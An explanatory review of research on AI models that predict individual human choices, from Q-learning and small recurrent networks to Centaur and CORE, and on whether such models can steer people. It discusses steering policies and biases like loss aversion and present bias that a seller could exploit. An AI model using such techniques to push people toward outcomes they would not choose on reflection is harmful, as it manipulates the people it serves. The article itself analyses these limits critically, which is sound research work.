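# How well AI systems can learn exploitable models of individual human decision-making

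## What it means to model and exploit one person's choices

People's choices follow patterns, and AI systems can learn those patterns from records of past choices. The result is a choice model, a formula or network that uses a person's situation and past choices to estimate how likely they are to choose each option. Psychologists build choice models to study how people learn and decide. But anyone who can predict how a person will respond to different rewards, offers or messages can also pick the one most likely to produce the choice they want that person to make. A model of one particular person may or may not do this better than a model of people on average, and a very simple laboratory task helps researchers study the parts of that question separately.

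### Two buttons and a hidden program

In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a task in which a person chooses 100 times between two sides of a screen and learns after each choice whether it earned a cent. A hidden algorithm places the rewards. It must put exactly 25 on each side, so neither side pays better overall, but it times them to steer the person toward one target side. With their algorithm, people chose the target side 69.8% of the time.

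A steering policy is a rule, like this one, that sets what a person sees or earns in order to produce a target behaviour. It is adaptive if it reacts to the person's choices, as this algorithm did, and fixed if it does not. The target share is the percentage of choices that go to the favoured option.

Removing the steering leaves a bandit task, an experiment in which a person repeatedly picks among options and learns from the rewards which is best. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Researchers like the task because it produces long, clean sequences of choices and because a model of it can be small enough to work through by hand.

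### A choice model worked by hand

A standard choice model for the bandit task has one part for learning and one for choosing. The learning part is Q-learning, which keeps a value Q for each option and moves it towards each reward received:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single reward moves the value. Only the chosen option's value changes. Psychologists often call this update the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and the two are equivalent in a task where a choice has no consequences beyond its immediate reward.

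The choosing part is the softmax, which turns the values into probabilities:

P(left) = e^(β × Q(left)) / (e^(β × Q(left)) + e^(β × Q(right)))

The inverse temperature β sets how closely the person's choices follow the values. When β is 0, the person presses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always press the button with the higher value.

Suppose that α is 0.4, β is 3, a reward counts as 1, and both values start at 0. Before the first choice, the model assigns each button a probability of 0.50. The person presses left and receives a reward. The value of left rises to 0 + 0.4 × (1 − 0) = 0.4 while right stays at 0, so the probability of pressing left next is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0) = 3.32 / 4.32, or 0.77. The person presses left again and gets nothing. The value of left falls to 0.4 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.24, and the probability of a third left press is 2.05 / 3.05, or 0.67.

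If someone learns more slowly, with α at 0.1, the same first payment would raise the probability of pressing left to only 0.57. An individual model is meant to capture such differences. Some of its parameters are fitted to one person by searching for the values of α and β that give that person's recorded choices the highest probability. A population model uses one set of parameters for everyone, but its predictions still vary from person to person, because two people with different luck on the first press have different histories by the second. That history is the only information the population model has about a person, which matters when someone says that a model "adapts to the individual".

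Two formulas with two parameters leave a lot out. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes the sequence of choices and rewards step by step, storing a summary of the past in its internal state and using it to compute the probabilities of the next choice. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, so nobody has to write the update rule by hand. The smallest networks in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) had 40 to 80 weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in classical models.

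### Scoring a prediction

The usual error score for a choice model is the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice the person made. Lower is better. In the example above, suppose the third press goes to the right. The model gave the three actual choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.77 and 0.33, so their scores are 0.69, 0.26 and 1.12, and the average is 0.69. A model that gave each option a probability of 0.50 every time would get the same average, because the confident-looking wrong prediction on the third press cancelled the gain from the good prediction on the second.

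Raising e to minus the score converts it back into a probability. For a two-option choice, a score of 0.69 becomes 0.50, and 0.44 becomes about 0.64. The second figure is the probability the model typically gave to the choice the person made (strictly, the geometric mean), not the share of choices it predicted correctly. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. On the first free choice between two slot machines, one of the paper's networks scored 0.444 and a simple model 0.543, which convert to typical probabilities of 0.64 and 0.58. Yet the networks, on average, gave the higher probability to the option the person took in 76% to 82% of cases, depending on the condition. Accuracy counts a prediction as correct whether the model gave it 0.51 or 0.99, while the negative log-likelihood improves as the probability given to the person's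 choice rises.

The number of options matters too. Guessing scores 1.39 with four options, compared with 0.69 with two. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports a much-cited score of 0.44 for Centaur, a language model further trained on the choices of tens of thousands of people. That figure averages over many experiments, some with more than two options, so converting it to a probability of 0.64 gives only a rough sense of its size. Guessing is also a weak baseline. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) points out that the rule "same as last time" can predict well in tasks where people learn from rewards. No model can reach a score of zero on real people, because they do not always choose the same way in the same situation. The best accuracy any model could reach is called the noise ceiling.

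### What the test leaves out of training

A model with enough parameters can fit any record of choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each equal to what the person did. Such a model fits the record perfectly but can't predict new choices. Researchers therefore score models on held-out data, which are choices they use only for testing, and the meaning of the score depends on which choices they hold out.

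One way to test a model is on people whose data it was not trained on. Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. On a smaller scale, *S1CogBench* (2026) includes a Rescorla-Wagner model with parameters fitted to 25 people, which scored 0.400 on the choices of six others. A good score on this kind of test shows that the model generalizes to new people, but it cannot show that the model has learned anything lasting about any one of them.

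A model can also be tested on held-out choices by a person whose other choices are in the training data. Ji-An and colleagues picked their test choices at random from throughout a single session. In a task of 160 choices, they used 120 for training, 20 for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and 20 for the test. This is a fair test of whether a fitted model captures a person's habits during that session, but it is an easy one, because the choices on either side of a test choice helped to fit the model.

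The hardest test is to fit a model to a person's choices on one day and score it, unchanged, on the same person's choices days or a month later. In between, the person may have slept badly, become better at the task or lost interest in it. Anyone who uses a stored model of a customer or user relies on this kind of prediction, even if the model was never tested this way.

Scores from different tests can't be compared directly, even when the tests seem to use the same task. The 0.400 in *S1CogBench* and the 0.444 from Luo and colleagues both come from the same two-machine game, but they don't show that a two-parameter formula beats a neural network. *S1CogBench* scored every free choice in a game, while Luo and colleagues focused mainly on the first. They also found that choices become easier to predict as a long game goes on.

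### Biases, and what makes one exploitable

A person has a decision bias when their choices systematically depart from what would best serve their own goals. Three kinds come up repeatedly in research on choice.

Loss aversion is giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. It can lead someone who wants as much money as possible, and can easily afford to lose, to refuse a long series of coin tosses that each pay 110 dollars on heads and cost 100 on tails. A seller can exploit this by presenting a price as a discount the buyer is about to lose.

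Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards and costs. For example, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. A subscription with a free first month and a tedious cancellation form makes money from people who keep putting off cancelling.

The tendency to repeat or alternate is a bias towards or away from the last choice, regardless of whether that choice was rewarded. For example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent can exploit a player who rarely throws rock twice in a row. A choice model can represent this tendency by adding another quantity to each option's value Q in the softmax. *Ten simple rules* calls this quantity a choice kernel, and it tracks how often the person has recently picked that option. Repetition isn't always a bias, since repeating a choice is sensible when good options stay good for a while.

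A regularity in a person's choices is exploitable when another party can use it to move them towards an outcome that the party wants and the person would not choose on reflection. Not every bias is exploitable in this sense. Somebody who always presses the left button, whatever rewards it gives, has a habit that loses them rewards, but no schedule of rewards will get them to press right. An exploitable regularity can also be reasonable. Learning from rewards is reasonable, and in the two-button task it is what allows the hidden algorithm to influence people's choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that people who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while people who leaned strongly to one side collected 24.6. The difference is worth only about three cents, but it is still a loss by the standard of the person's own goal, which was to collect as many rewards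 as possible.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that AI can model your choices and use them against you combines three claims: a model predicts people in general, it predicts a given person better with that person's own data than without, and that data also makes the person easier to steer. The gain from individual data is the improvement in prediction or steering that comes from using a person's own data.

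A model can predict people well because people are alike. Most people faced with two slot machines pick the one that has paid more, and a model that has learned this will do well on nearly everyone. Measuring the gain from individual data requires scoring predictions with and without that data on the same choices. Luo and colleagues ran something close to this comparison. Their networks achieved most of their accuracy without information about who was playing. Adding that information raised average accuracy from 81.1% to 81.9% in games that allowed one free choice, and from 73.1% to 75.9% in games that allowed six. With their simple model, fitting each person separately raised accuracy by half a percentage point in the longer games but lowered it by almost a point in the shorter ones.

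Steering a person's choices takes more than predicting them, because prediction tests use situations that have already occurred, whereas a steering policy creates new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about AI agents, describes a case where two models imply exactly the same observed behaviour but favour opposite decisions after an intervention, so the observed behaviour can't be used to tell them apart. The same difficulty applies to people. A model may have learned that a person tends to press left in the evening without learning what would make them press right.

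An accurate model can help a steerer. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, simulated a chooser that followed Q-learning and compared fixed reward schedules. A schedule designed for Q-learning drew 64% of choices to the target. One designed for a different learning model drew 53%, slightly worse than the 55% from the rule of thumb of putting all the target's rewards first. This result concerns having the right kind of model and leaves open whether fitting the model to one person adds anything. Accounting for individual differences may improve prediction without changing the best steering policy. For example, if a fast learner and a slow learner both respond best to early rewards on the target side, telling them apart does not help the steerer.

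Successfully steering someone's choices is weak evidence of having modelled that individual. The algorithm in the opening example contained no fitted model of anyone; its designers started from the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used an RNN to steer people, but they had trained it on other people's choices.

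Showing that an individual model adds steering power requires a direct comparison. Researchers would randomly assign people to either a policy that uses an individual model of them or a similar policy that uses a population model, then compare the target shares. Both policies would have to react to the person's choices during the session. Otherwise, researchers couldn't separate the benefit of fitting a model to the person from the benefit of responding to the person at all.

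## Models trained on the choices of many people

For decades psychologists wrote population models by hand, with a few parameters and a separate formula for each kind of task. Larger datasets now let them train neural networks on the same choices, and the networks usually predict new people's choices better than the handwritten models do. The improvement could come from a more accurate model of how people in general behave, or from better use of what a person has done so far in the session.

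### From Q-learning to recurrent networks

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues compared hand-built models with neural networks on a four-option bandit task. Each option gave between 1 and 100 points, and these rewards drifted over 150 choices, so people had to keep learning. The dataset holds 617,871 choices by 862 people. The team trained every model on data from 80% of the people, used another 10% to choose settings such as network size, and tested the models on the remaining 86 people.

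The researchers built a model by hand, starting with the two-parameter model from the last section, Q-learning with a softmax. They tried many additions from the psychological literature and kept the best combination, which had six parameters. In this model, the value of an option fades back to a starting level when a person doesn't choose it. The model also allows for perseveration, the tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It reached 60.6% accuracy on unseen people, where guessing gives 25%. An RNN reached 68.3%, and its lead grew with the amount of training data. The researchers derived these percentages from the prediction loss, so the figures may be closer to the "typical probability" of the last section than to a count of correct guesses.

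The hand-built model already included perseveration, so the RNN must have learned some other pattern. To identify it, the team replaced the model's formulas with small neural networks and removed one restriction at a time.

The first hybrid could learn any rule for combining a reward with the option's old value. It scored 60.8%, no significant improvement, and the rule it learned looked much like ordinary Q-learning. The next version could also take the values of the other options into account. A person may value winning 50 points differently when the alternatives have been yielding 10 than when they have been yielding 90. Accuracy rose to 65.4%. The last version had separate memories of past rewards and past actions, and it matched the unrestricted RNN at 68.3%.

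A single running value for each option doesn't record whether the reward has just gone up or down. Suppose one person picks the same option twice and earns 30 points and then 60, while another earns 90 and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.4, Q-learning gives the option a value of 49.2 for the first person and 63.6 for the second, so it predicts that the second is more likely to stay. People in the experiment instead stayed more often when the reward had just gone up. The hybrids with context or memory reproduced this pattern, while the best hand-built model predicted the reverse.

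In Q-learning, the same value records the past and drives the next choice. The memory hybrid separates these roles by converting each new reward directly into a value, while its memory sets how strongly that value depends on the size of the reward. Some parts of the memory track the last few rewards and others track the whole history. The same reward produces a lower value early in a game than later, which fits people who explore more at first. Eckstein and colleagues tested simpler formulas in which only the learning rate changes over time. These did slightly better than the best fixed formula but much worse than the RNN.

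None of these models had parameters fitted to the people in the test. The whole gain of nearly eight points came from a better general rule for predicting from a history.

### Gambles and strategic games

The technique of swapping parts of a formula for networks comes from 2021 work on gambles by Joshua Peterson and colleagues. According to Oh and Gobet's summary in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a network trained on about 13,000 choice problems captured regularities missing from all 21 existing theories. It recovered the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, without anyone building it in. The results also showed that the value people place on an outcome depends on the context, in ways that were not part of any existing theory.

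Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues did the same for strategic games in 2025, using 90,000 decisions in 2,400 matrix games, in which each player's payoff depends on what both players choose. Oh and Gobet report that the sophistication of people's strategies varied with the game, and that theories with fixed parameters could not account for this variation. Because both datasets cover a wide variety of problems, they are good evidence about how choices depend on the situation, which is the first of the three claims in the last section. They provide no evidence about the other two.

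### Centaur

Each of these models works on one kind of task. Centaur, the language model from the last section, works on any experiment that researchers can write out as text. Binz and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset covers 160 experiments, 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session: the instructions, what appeared on the screen, each response and any feedback.

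Training left Llama's own weights alone. The team added low-rank adapters, which are small correction matrices placed beside the large ones. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

output = XW + α × X × L₁ × L₂

Here α is a scaling constant, not a learning rate. L₁ is tall and narrow and L₂ is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would contain 64 million weights, and the rank-8 adapters used for Centaur would add 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters have 0.15% as many parameters as the original model. Training adjusted the adapters to predict only the human responses, not the rest of the text. It made a single pass through the data, which took about five days on one graphics processor.

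The main test used the held-out tenth of participants, and three further tests used experiments that are not in Psych-101. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
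| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one case. Its lead hardly changed when the cover story replaced spaceships in search of treasure with magic carpets. Its lead looks largest in the third row, partly because the specialised model did barely better than chance there (guessing among three options scores 1.10). That model's parameters came from a two-machine game and did not transfer well. On logical reasoning, training on other people's choices helped, but both scores are high, given that guessing among five options would score 1.61.

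Psychologists often fit cognitive models to each person separately. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters for everyone, which makes sense for a test on people who weren't in the training data. Centaur therefore outperformed only other population models, and the result doesn't show how it would compare with a simple formula fitted to the person in question.

Many of the original experiments also used pictures or timed displays, whereas Centaur works from text versions. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that nobody has given people these text versions.

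### How much Centaur's size matters

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On held-out people in familiar experiments, size made little difference. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur. Training on Psych-101 improved scores by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters improved them by 0.019. For the 14-billion-parameter model, each doubling of the same kind of training data improved scores by less than the one before, and the last doubling improved them by 0.008.

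The results differed on eighteen new experiments that were outside the training data. The scores of the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter language model that had no training on human choices. So a small model is enough to predict new people's choices in a situation that the training data cover. In a new kind of situation, size still helps a great deal, and training on other experiments may not help a small model much.

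Critics have asked whether such models use an experiment's content at all. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raised the possibility that Centaur mostly continues the pattern of a person's past choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on 27 experiments by removing parts of the transcript in stages and measuring how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained. A value of 1 means the model kept its full advantage, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

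The models kept 0.84 of their advantage when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions. The figure fell to −0.12 when they also replaced the details of what people saw and earned with vague phrases such as "some points", and to −0.26 when they left only a minimal instruction and the choices. Xie and Zhu had recovered good accuracy from choices alone on two tasks, but Oh and Gobet found that those tasks were not typical.

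This is strong evidence that the trained models depend on the content, but weaker evidence about how much information past choices contain. The models had trained on full transcripts, and a negative figure means that they made confident mistakes when given stripped ones. A model trained from the start on bare sequences of choices might do considerably better.

### A larger dataset and a result about chatbots

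Psych-101 has since grown into Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced the dataset in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* and used it to score many off-the-shelf language models. They found that on tasks Centaur had not trained on, it still predicted people better than its base model did, with an average effect size of 0.28 (about a quarter of a standard deviation).

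Their main finding was that language models trained to be assistants predicted human responses worse than the raw models they came from. The average effect was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in an early generation to 0.16 in a recent one. These effects are small, but they are evidence against the assumption that a more capable assistant is automatically a better model of human choice. Reasoning tasks were among those with the largest gaps, perhaps because developers reward correct answers and people often give incorrect ones.

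### CORE, a small model built around memory

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes CORE, a model with 452,608 parameters, roughly 155,000 times fewer than Centaur. CORE was not trained on ordinary text, and it consists almost entirely of six layers of memory. It converts a transcript of a session into a sequence of speech sounds and processes them one at a time.

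Each layer's memory is a set of tables of numbers linking keys to stored contents. A key works like an address. For every new sound, the layer uses its current input to compute a key to store under, a query to look up, a forgetting factor and a learning rate. It then does the following:

1. It multiplies the old memory by the forgetting factor, so that stored content fades.
2. It looks up what the faded memory holds under the key and subtracts this from the input. The difference is the prediction error.
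3. It multiplies the prediction error by the learning rate and adds the result to the memory under that key.
4. It looks up the query and passes the answer on to the next layer.

After the last layer, a softmax turns the output into a probability for each button the person could press.

Steps 1 to 3 amount to this:

new memory = faded memory + learning rate × (input − what the faded memory holds under the key) × key

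If we shrink the memory to a single number and set the key to 1, this becomes

new value = faded value + learning rate × (input − faded value)

Without fading, this is the Q-learning rule. In the earlier example, an unrewarded press lowered the left button's value from 0.4 to 0.24. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the value would first fade to 0.36 and then fall to 0.216.

The full model differs from Q-learning in two useful ways. Keys let one memory hold many things at once, because content stored under one key barely affects what is retrieved with a very different key. CORE also recomputes the forgetting factor and the learning rate at every step, whereas Q-learning's α is fixed. When Binz and Schulz ran CORE on experiments made up of several separate games, they found two patterns that nobody had programmed: in the layer they examined, most of the learning rates fell as a game went on,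 and most of the memory became shorter-lived at the start of the next game.

The memory starts empty at the beginning of every session, so nothing carries over from one session to the next.

Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million button presses from 137 of the experiments in Psych-201 and tested it on 597,873 choices from held-out sessions. Dividing their totals by the number of choices gives CORE a score of 0.44, where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.65. A Transformer (the standard architecture behind language models) with the same number of layers and the same width as CORE scored 0.55. CORE beat the Transformer in all 62 studies and Centaur in 47 of them.

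The comparison with the Transformer is reasonably fair. The Transformer split text into word fragments, while CORE used speech sounds, but CORE lost only about a tenth of its lead when Binz and Schulz gave it the same word fragments.

The comparison with Centaur is uneven. Binz and Schulz don't describe refitting Centaur on the new data. Centaur was trained on Psych-101 in its original wording, but the test used the larger Psych-201, which a pipeline of language models had transcribed again. This puts Centaur at a disadvantage on unfamiliar experiments and phrasing. There may also be a bias in Centaur's favor, since Psych-201 includes the older experiments and Centaur could have trained on some of the sessions in the test. A fair comparison would train Llama on the same 7 million choices.

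Every study in CORE's test also supplied sessions for its training, so the scores don't measure how well it predicts people in new experiments. A large language model's knowledge of the world, which CORE lacks, should help most there. The result does show that predicting people in familiar experiments requires neither a huge model nor knowledge from outside the laboratory. Small models by Oh and Gobet support the same conclusion.

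### People in general, or this person's session?

All of these models use the session so far, and earlier choices can carry information about both the task and the person. Almost anybody who tried the third slot machine and earned 90 points would try it again, so that history helps the model mainly by showing how good the machine is. But if someone has pressed the same button twenty times in a row regardless of the points it gave, the model can learn something about that person. Both kinds of information improve the prediction, and we can't separate their effects using a single score.

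The test by Oh and Gobet doesn't separate them either, because blanking out what people had earned removed information about both the options and the person's experience.

One of Binz and Schulz's tests roughly shows how much the session as a whole matters. With one memory layer instead of six, CORE could still pick up simple preferences but could not learn how choices and outcomes were connected within a session. Its score worsened from 0.44 to 0.60, which probably overstates the session's importance because a single layer is also worse at interpreting the task on the screen.

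Luo and colleagues tried carrying information from one game to the next. Their networks learned how much weight to give the previous game, and the learned weights fell between 0.02 and 0.25, where 0 means none. These low weights don't establish that a player's past hardly matters. According to the paper, the carried-over history came from the instructed part of each game, where the experimenters dictate which machine to play, and choices that people did not make freely reveal little about their habits.

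In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues added available personal details to the transcripts, such as age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. These details had almost no effect on predictions of each participant's responses (−0.02 to 0.02, depending on the model), even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. However, the researchers only put the details in the prompt and did not train the models to use them.

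Training on many people's answers may help a model predict an individual's. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaire answers and personal writing from a large number of people. Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicted withheld answers with an average accuracy of 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. The comparison doesn't show whether Chiron did better because it made better use of the record or because it had learned how people in general answer such questions.

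Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, come closest to isolating what a person's own record contributes, because they varied whose record the model received. On bandit tasks, their model scored 0.810 with no record from another task, 0.798 with a stranger's and 0.774 with the person's own.

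## Fitting a model to one person from few choices

How well a model fits one person depends on how many choices that person has made, and most people's records are short. In the human experiments that Ji-An and colleagues modelled with tiny RNNs, each person completed 150 to 200 trials, or rounds of a task. But an RNN trained on a single subject needed 500 to 3,000 trials to predict better than the classical formulas, and with much less data it predicted worse. Fitting a model with fewer choices requires using data from other people or collecting choices that reveal more about the person.

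### What a tiny network has to learn

Q-learning with a softmax fixes the form of the model in advance and leaves only α and β to estimate. A network also has to learn the form, which takes more data but can reveal rules that nobody had thought of.

One example comes from two monkeys that completed 15,500 trials between them. They chose between two options, one of which paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the two swapped without warning. A network with only two units predicted their choices best. Each unit holds one number that changes from trial to trial, much like an option's value in Q-learning. When Ji-An and colleagues examined the network for one of the monkeys, they found an odd pattern after unrewarded choices. Q-learning moves the value of an unrewarded option towards zero. In the network, it drifted towards the value of the other option:

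new Q(chosen) = old Q(chosen) + α × (Q(other) − old Q(chosen))

Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.4, the other has 0.3, and α is 0.4. After an unrewarded choice, Q-learning lowers the chosen option to 0.24, which makes a switch more likely than not. The drift rule lowers it only to 0.36, so the monkey will probably stay.

Adding this rule to the standard formula made it nearly as accurate as the network. So researchers may need very long records only once, to find the right formula. After that, they could fit its few parameters to other subjects using far fewer trials.

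### Learning from everyone else's choices

Ji-An and colleagues reduced the data requirement more directly with knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the output of a larger one. It works as follows:

1. A "teacher" network trains on the choices of all subjects. Besides past choices and rewards, its input includes a subject vector, a short list of numbers specific to one subject. Training adjusts the vectors together with the network's shared weights.
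2. The teacher processes one subject's trials, using that subject's vector, and outputs a probability for every option on every trial.
3. A tiny "student" network trains on the same trials. Its target is the teacher's probabilities, not the choices the subject made.

The third step helps because a probability carries more information than a choice. Say the subject pressed left on a trial where the teacher gave left a probability of 0.77, and let q be the student's probability for left. Training on the choice itself would minimise −ln q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. Distillation minimises

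−(0.77 × ln q + 0.23 × ln(1 − q))

which is lowest when q is exactly 0.77. A single trial then shows the student how strongly the subject leaned towards left. Without the teacher, the student would have to work this out from many similar trials.

The team tested the method on one mouse from a group of 17. In the task, each option usually led to one of two states. The link between options and states changed from time to time, as did the chance of a reward in each state. The student beat the best cognitive model with 350 of the mouse's trials, whereas a network trained on that mouse alone needed 3,000.

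This is a large saving in data, but the figure comes from one representative mouse, and most of the information came from outside those 350 trials. The dataset holds 230,237 trials, and the teacher also trained on the other 16 mice, which had all done the same task. The 350 trials are what a new subject must add when a large dataset on that exact task exists. A cognitive model can also borrow from other subjects, so the fairest comparison would be with one that did.

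### The tests on people

Ji-An and colleagues used three existing datasets of human choices. In one, 1,010 people chose among three options whose chances of paying off changed. In another, 918 people played a four-option bandit task with drifting rewards. In the third, 1,961 people did a two-stage task, where a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice.

Student networks with 5 to 20 units predicted choices best. Even those with two to four units beat every classical model that tracks the same number of changing quantities. Some of the improvements were "numerically modest", in the paper's words.

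The test trials were scattered among the training trials from the same session, which makes the test easy. If somebody got bored halfway through and began alternating between options, the fit would reflect it, because some of the bored choices were in the training data. Ji-An and colleagues chose this design because people learn during a session, so training on the first half and testing on the second would have mixed up the quality of the model with the effect of learning. The design is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't test how well a stored model would predict a person's choices after their behavior has changed.

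The tests also compare one kind of individual model with another, so they don't measure how much individual data helps. Measuring that would require running the teacher with an average vector instead of the person's own.

### How much one choice reveals

Simple arithmetic shows why records have to be so long. Suppose people repeat their last choice 60% of the time on average, and one person repeats 70% of the time. Each time this person repeats, the choice is 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 times as likely for a 70% repeater as for an average person. Each time they switch, it is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 times as likely. We combine the evidence from many choices by multiplying these ratios or, more conveniently, by adding their natural logarithms, which are 0.1542 and −0.2877. A 70% repeater therefore produces, on average,

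0.7 × 0.1542 − 0.3 × 0.2877 = 0.0216

per trial. The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the negative log-likelihood. Evidence of ten to one takes ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so it takes about 107 trials. Even then, the evidence would point the wrong way for about one such person in eight, simply through luck.

The same number measures how much knowing this person's repeat rate improves predictions. On this person's choices, a model that expects 70% repeats has a negative log-likelihood of 0.6109, and a model that expects 60% has 0.6325. The difference is again 0.0216, because both calculations average the difference between the same two logarithms. Dividing 2.3 by the gain from individual data therefore gives the number of choices needed, on average, for tenfold evidence in favor of the individual model over the general one. Small differences between people take many choices to detect and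 don't improve predictions much once detected.

### Starting from the average

A model has to predict a person's choices long before it has data from 107 trials. It could ignore the person's record and use the population average, or rely on the record alone, which is risky when the record is short. For example, someone who repeats nine of their first ten choices probably doesn't have a true repeat rate of 90%.

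Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. The person's estimate starts at the population average and moves towards their own record as choices accumulate. For a repeat rate, the usual formula is

estimate = (n × own rate + k × population average) / (n + k)

where n is the number of choices the person has made and k is the number of choices that the population average counts for. The value of k comes from how much people differ. If repeat rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around the average of 60%, k is (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² − 1 = 23. (This assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions.) After nine repeats in ten choices, the estimate is (9 + 13.8) / 33, or 69%. If the person keeps this up for 100 choices, it rises to 84%. In a population where people are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, k would be 95, and nine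 repeats in ten would move the estimate only to 63%.

Setting k to zero gives a model fitted to one person in isolation. As we saw in the slot-machine games of Luo and colleagues, fitting a simple model to each person separately lowered its accuracy in the shorter games. Partial pooling protects against this, but it makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are until they have made many choices. A general model works worst for these same people.

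A neural network can similarly start a new person's vector at the average, or at the vectors of people who seem similar, and then adjust it by training on the new person's choices. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes networks that skip the separate fitting step. It suggests using them in medicine, for example, where the records of similar patients would set the starting assumptions and a new patient's few observations would update them.

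### Asking more revealing questions

Repeating or switching is a weak clue, because both kinds of person do both. Some choices separate people far better. Imagine that a population contains a cautious type and a bold type, and that 90% of cautious people turn down a certain gamble but only 30% of bold people do. When a cautious person answers, the average evidence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.7) = 0.79 nats

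so about three questions of this quality provide tenfold evidence. That is the same amount of evidence as in the repetition example, from about one thirty-sixth of the choices.

An adaptive questioning procedure searches for such questions automatically. It keeps a list of possible types, or of possible values for a parameter such as loss aversion, with a probability for each. For each possible question, it calculates how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the person on average. If both types are equally likely at the start, the average reduction is 0.205 nats for the gamble above, but only 0.005 nats for a gamble that 95% of cautious people and 90% of bold people turn down. The procedure selects the question with the largest average reduction, updates the probabilities after the answer, and repeats the calculation. If the person turns down the first gamble, the odds that they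 are cautious rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and a different question may then be the best.

Economists have built such a procedure, called dynamically optimised sequential experimentation (DOSE), to measure loss aversion and time preference (how people weigh money now against money later).

A fixed list of questions can work poorly for people with unusual time preferences. In *Trust and Time Preference* (2022), everyone answered the same 12 questions about whether they would rather have a smaller sum today or $25, $30 or $40 in one to eight weeks. The researchers set the smaller sums using discount rates from an earlier experiment, because a badly chosen pair reveals nothing. For example, nearly everyone would take $40 today over $20 tomorrow. But sums that suit a typical person can be just as uninformative for someone unusually patient or impatient, who may give the same answer to most of the questions.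 An adaptive procedure would change the amounts after a few such answers.

The calculation takes a lot of computing power when a question can combine many options. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) handles this by tracking a large sample of possible preferences, reweighting them after each answer, and searching for good questions partly at random. The paper tests this in simulations and aims to estimate a group's preferences, so it is evidence that the computation works, but not of how quickly the method would learn about one real person.

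Real people also make mistakes and tire of being questioned. An adaptive procedure relies on assumptions about how each type of person answers, and if those assumptions are wrong, it can quickly assign a high probability to the wrong type. It also requires control over what the person is asked. A shop has some of that control when it decides which offer to display next, but there is none when the only data is a record of past purchases.

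### Chess players

Chess offers a huge number of choices by the same people, which psychology experiments lack, and it has strong population models. The Maia project trains networks that use the position and the players' ratings (a measure of playing strength) to predict the move a person will make, which is often not the best one. The latest version, Maia-3, comes from *Chessformer* (2026) and predicts the exact move 57.1% of the time.

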